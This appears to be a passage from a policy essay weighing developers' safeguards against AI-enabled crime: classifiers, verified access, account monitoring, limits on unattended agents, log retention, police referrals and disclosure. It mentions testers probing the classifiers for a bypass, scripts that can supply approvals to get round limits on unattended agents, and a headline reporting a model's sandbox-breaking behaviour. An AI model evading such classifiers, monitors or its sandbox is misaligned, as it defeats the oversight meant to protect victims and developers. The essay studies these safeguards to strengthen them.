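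A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill, for example by leaving cyberattack material out of its training. The effect may be limited, because hacking also draws on general programming skill, which the developer wants to keep. Suppose a developer's old model scores 30 percent on a hacking test, and its new model scores 80 percent but would have scored 90 if trained on the cyberattack material. Leaving the material out doubled the new model's failure rate, from 10 to 20 percent, but cancelled only a sixth of the improvement over the old model.

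If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, people with suitable hardware can run it where the developer cannot monitor or ban them. Removing a skill from the model before release is one of the few safeguards that still have some effect afterward, although a capable group could train the skill back in. Security testers lose the same help as criminals. A test score doesn't measure how many crimes the removal would prevent, since an operator whose first attempt fails can try again.

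### Restricting a capability to verified users

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and initially went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic has kept the split since. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

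Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. In the June version, when a classifier detected a request in a restricted area, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. The classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on Anthropic's cyberattack tests, although those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way past them, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible, so it aims to make evasion slow and costly enough that people can be caught before they do it at scale.

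This safeguard suits the top left cell because it withholds the most capable execution from people who could not commit the crime without it. OpenAI has also concluded that such models need stronger protection. In *Path to Astra*, it rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. The rating means that a suitably equipped model can find new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many strongly defended targets without a human directing every stage.

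Lawful users get weaker answers because of the restriction. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests, and it sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus. Early data showed the switch in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but a biologist would have encountered it far more often. Lawful users may now be affected less. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Outsiders would need to see a sample of the requests that are no longer blocked to check that claim.

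Anthropic's September 2026 threat report seems to support the split. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models in the cases it covered, apart from one case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). However, the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December and August, and Fable had been on sale for less than three months of that period. The operators still broke into many organisations using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so they may not have needed the stronger model.

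Verification also identifies the account holder, who may not be the person using the account. In the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI access key stolen during the intrusions. Verified accounts would be especially attractive to thieves, so a developer that offers these accounts needs to keep monitoring them after it approves the customer.

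### Monitoring accounts and limiting unattended work

A criminal can divide a plan into requests that each look harmless. Account-level monitoring can examine those requests together, so it suits crimes where the model does a lot of the work or gives tailored advice over several weeks.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that look for warning signs in what users write and how they behave, including patterns across conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and decide whether to dismiss it, investigate further or ban the user. After a ban, OpenAI may close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

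The Tumbler Ridge shooter got past that last step. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company found the shooter's second account only after her name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban. Even perfect detection would cover only one company's accounts, and an operator can avoid it by splitting a crime among different developers' models.

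Monitoring can reduce lawful users' privacy even when nobody bans them, because staff may read their conversations. It also may not reliably distinguish them from criminals. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) cites Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who thinks current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist working out a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. Barez argues that only patterns across several sessions can reveal a credible threat. This supports monitoring accounts rather than judging single messages, but it also requires the developer to keep and analyse much more of what people write.

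Limits on unattended operation reduce how much a model can do before a person must decide whether it continues. If the freight company's attacker had needed to give approval after every 50 commands, the theft would have paused about six times instead of twice. An operator set on stealing the records would probably have given approval each time, but the pauses would have slowed the attack and the approvals would have given a prosecutor more evidence of intent. The Mexican operator typed a prompt about every five commands, so a limit of 50 would hardly have affected that breach.

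Developers are selling agents that let users set the rules. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) introduces always-on agents of this kind, with a separate check before an agent acts. Rules set by the user protect that user from an agent's mistakes, but they give victims little protection from a criminal user. A limit meant to prevent crime therefore has to be one that the user cannot switch off.

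Such a limit would annoy people who leave an agent to test software overnight. It is also hard to enforce, because the agentic loop often runs on the operator's computer, where a script can supply the approvals. Anthropic notes that anyone can download attack frameworks with much of the tooling that a state-sponsored group had to build in 2025. The developer can still slow or cap the requests that reach its servers, with stricter caps for new or suspicious accounts.

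### Keeping records

Keeping records lets the developer notice an attack spread over many requests, and lets an investigator reconstruct afterwards how the operator and the model divided the work. It does not reduce the model's contribution to a crime.

With the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers and through other companies' platforms. Anthropic says it will not train new Claude models on this data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Thirty days is probably long enough to spot an attack in progress but too short for many investigations, because a victim who discovers a theft after six weeks would find the records gone unless someone had already asked Anthropic to preserve them.

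The drawback is that lawful customers' confidential work sits on the developer's servers for a month. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns business customers that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility". For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. Those are small numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users, though one request may cover many conversations. Both criminals and customers who object to this storage can instead run an open model on their own machines.

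### Notifying the police

A call to the police can prevent a crime even if the model made no difference to it, because the conversation reveals the plan. Calling the police is therefore the most important safeguard for the bottom right cell.

OpenAI's rule for referring cases was narrow before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Al-Sibai, writing in Futurism, quotes the company as saying it may refer a case involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary explains in a letter that when OpenAI banned the shooter's first account in June 2025, it did not identify the credible and imminent planning its threshold required.

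The letter, sent 16 days after the shooting, describes several changes. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and a periodic review of the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

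Some of this work had begun months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. That makes the failure look more avoidable, because OpenAI could have applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned. The letter does not mention a review of those accounts.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without those numbers, and an estimate of how many dangerous users the company missed, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new rule works well.

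Rijo also describes a case that OpenAI cited as evidence of success. A Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before a conditional release. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies are missing, the court cannot tell whether ChatGPT encouraged him or whether he was responding to its suggestions. A referral that leads to a prosecution should include both sides of the conversation.

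The main objection to these referrals is privacy. Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer quoted by Kitson, argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could infringe constitutional rights. Her argument is strongest against laws that require monitoring, since the US Constitution mostly restrains governments. Other objections apply to voluntary schemes too. People who fear that a chatbot will report them may stop confiding in it, including some who would have been talked out of violence. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, warns that monitoring tools could flag minority groups disproportionately, and that AI companies lack a therapist's training and professional accountability.

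These drawbacks seem acceptable when a trained reviewer finds a credible threat to someone's life. They are much harder to justify for property crime or vague anger, where a mistaken police visit could do more harm than the referral prevents. Telling users in advance when the company will contact the police would be fairer, but it would push some dangerous users to a model that nobody monitors.

### The argument that another model would have helped

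Developers can object to almost any refusal or restriction by arguing that the operator would use another model, so the safeguard would burden lawful users and prevent nothing. This can be true of one developer's safeguard against one operator.

As with the but-for test, every developer can make the same argument, even if they could withhold help from everyone by all refusing. Suppose five companies offer equally useful models, and each refusal makes one operator in ten give up while the rest try another model. Each company can excuse itself by pointing to the other four. If four companies refuse and operators try those four first, 34 percent give up (1 − 0.9⁴) and the fifth company helps the other 66 percent. If the fifth company also refuses, nobody gets help.

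If only one company refuses a request, it still stops the operators who give up after one attempt. Its refusal also makes the next company's refusal more effective, because fewer alternatives remain. Since operators can switch to another company's model, assessing each developer's safeguard separately can understate its value. A regulator can avoid most of this problem by asking what would happen if every developer had to adopt the safeguard.

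The argument's strength depends on how good the substitutes are. An earlier study by Cisco Talos found that uncensored models had limited value for criminals and that many sellers of criminal models were running scams, so many criminals chose to abuse legitimate models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), which covers the later Talos research, reports that hackers of all skill levels were still using mostly closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. This suggests that many operators would be worse off if they had to switch.

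But open models are improving, and companies cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, whatever they later agree. If the fifth model in the example were open, the 66 percent could always use it. Making other models refuse a kind of attack achieves less if a freely downloadable model can already carry it out. The case for restricting abilities that only two or three companies' models have is much stronger, even if doing so only gives defenders time until open models catch up.

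The same reasoning applies to public information. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even when that detail is available elsewhere online, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The change makes sense only if a chatbot's answer can offer something a search doesn't, such as speed or a convenient comparison. That is in tension with OpenAI's defence in Florida that its answers were publicly available, though a company can reasonably take a precaution without accepting that the lack of it caused a death.

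### What developers record and publish

Apportioning contribution gives developers a reason to be careful about what they record. Investigators can use a log to work out who planned a crime, but a court can use the same log as evidence that the company knew about it. The Tumbler Ridge claimants based much of their case on an alleged internal recommendation to call the police. A company whose staff had never looked at the account would have no such document to explain.

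If liability depends only on what employees actually knew, a developer can protect itself by monitoring less. The doctrine of wilful blindness addresses this only in the worst cases. Courts can reduce the incentive by asking what a reasonable monitoring system would have found. Logs can also help a developer. For example, OpenAI needs them to prove its claim that ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter more than 1,800 times.

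Developers also choose which crimes the public hears about. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the "most notable and novel" it found. Choosing such cases is a sensible way to warn other companies, but averaging the model's share across them would give a misleading figure for AI-enabled crime in general. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is broader, though the company selected those cases too.

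A company may have the opposite reason to leave a case out. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticises OpenAI's April post on community safety for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge or any other specific act of violence. The post came days after Sam Altman apologised for the failure to alert the police. OpenAI has since promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and supporting data. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing any particular measure, so it can leave out whatever looks bad.

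Compulsory disclosure can leave out a great deal too. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the financial filings US securities rules require from the companies involved, and found that the companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed either before the incident or in its next filing. The incidents were of every kind, including discrimination and system failures, so the figures may not hold for crimes. Such filings are also written for investors, and harm to a stranger matters to them only if it may cost the company money.

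### Independent access and standard reports

Independent access would let someone other than the developer check the complete sessions. OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 that could serve as a template. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangement includes a secure site at the company and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Examiners could use a similar site to check a disputed finding about a crime without removing users' conversations from the company.

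The pilot was not designed for criminal cases, and a company that invites its own assessors can stop inviting them. Claimants would have little reason to trust the examiners unless a court or regulator appointed them. Users might object to another group of strangers being able to read their chats, and a defendant might object if examiners published findings before trial.

Regulators can already force some disclosure. After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena for details about model security, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. But a subpoena usually comes after the harm and covers one company, and the public may never see the results.

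Kitson describes a proposal for independent bodies that would set the rules for reporting threats, assess flagged conversations and manage data sharing while protecting users' anonymity. Such a body could develop expertise that individual companies lack, and could notice one person using several companies' models. But it would have to end a user's anonymity once it decided to call the police. A central collection of people's most alarming conversations would be a tempting target for hackers and governments, and an extra review could delay a response by hours when an attack is close.

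Standard incident reports would require less access to private conversations. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. For AI-enabled crimes, a useful form would have the company state what any percentage includes and excludes, the baseline for any claim about the model's effect, which records it has deleted, and how it chose the case. To limit selective publication, a regulator could require a report on every banned account linked to a completed crime and on a random sample of other banned accounts.

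Disclosure rules have had mixed results in other industries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Their example from cybersecurity is less encouraging. After US regulators issued guidance in 2011, companies began disclosing cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the disclosures became a poorer guide to later breaches. A form that asks for numbers and methods would be harder to fill with standard warnings.

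Companies will also object that a candid report would help the lawyers suing them. For air accidents, American law bars lawyers in a damages claim from using the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, but lets them use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI incidents would protect a developer's analysis of what its model contributed while leaving the prompts and replies available to victims. The rule would put victims at some disadvantage, because a company's own admission is often the most persuasive evidence they could have.

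Detailed reports could teach criminals which methods work, so the public version would have to describe how the operator and the model divided the work but leave out the technique. Reporting rules would also miss operators who run open models on their own computers, so the published figures would overstate the share of AI-enabled crime for which hosted models are responsible.
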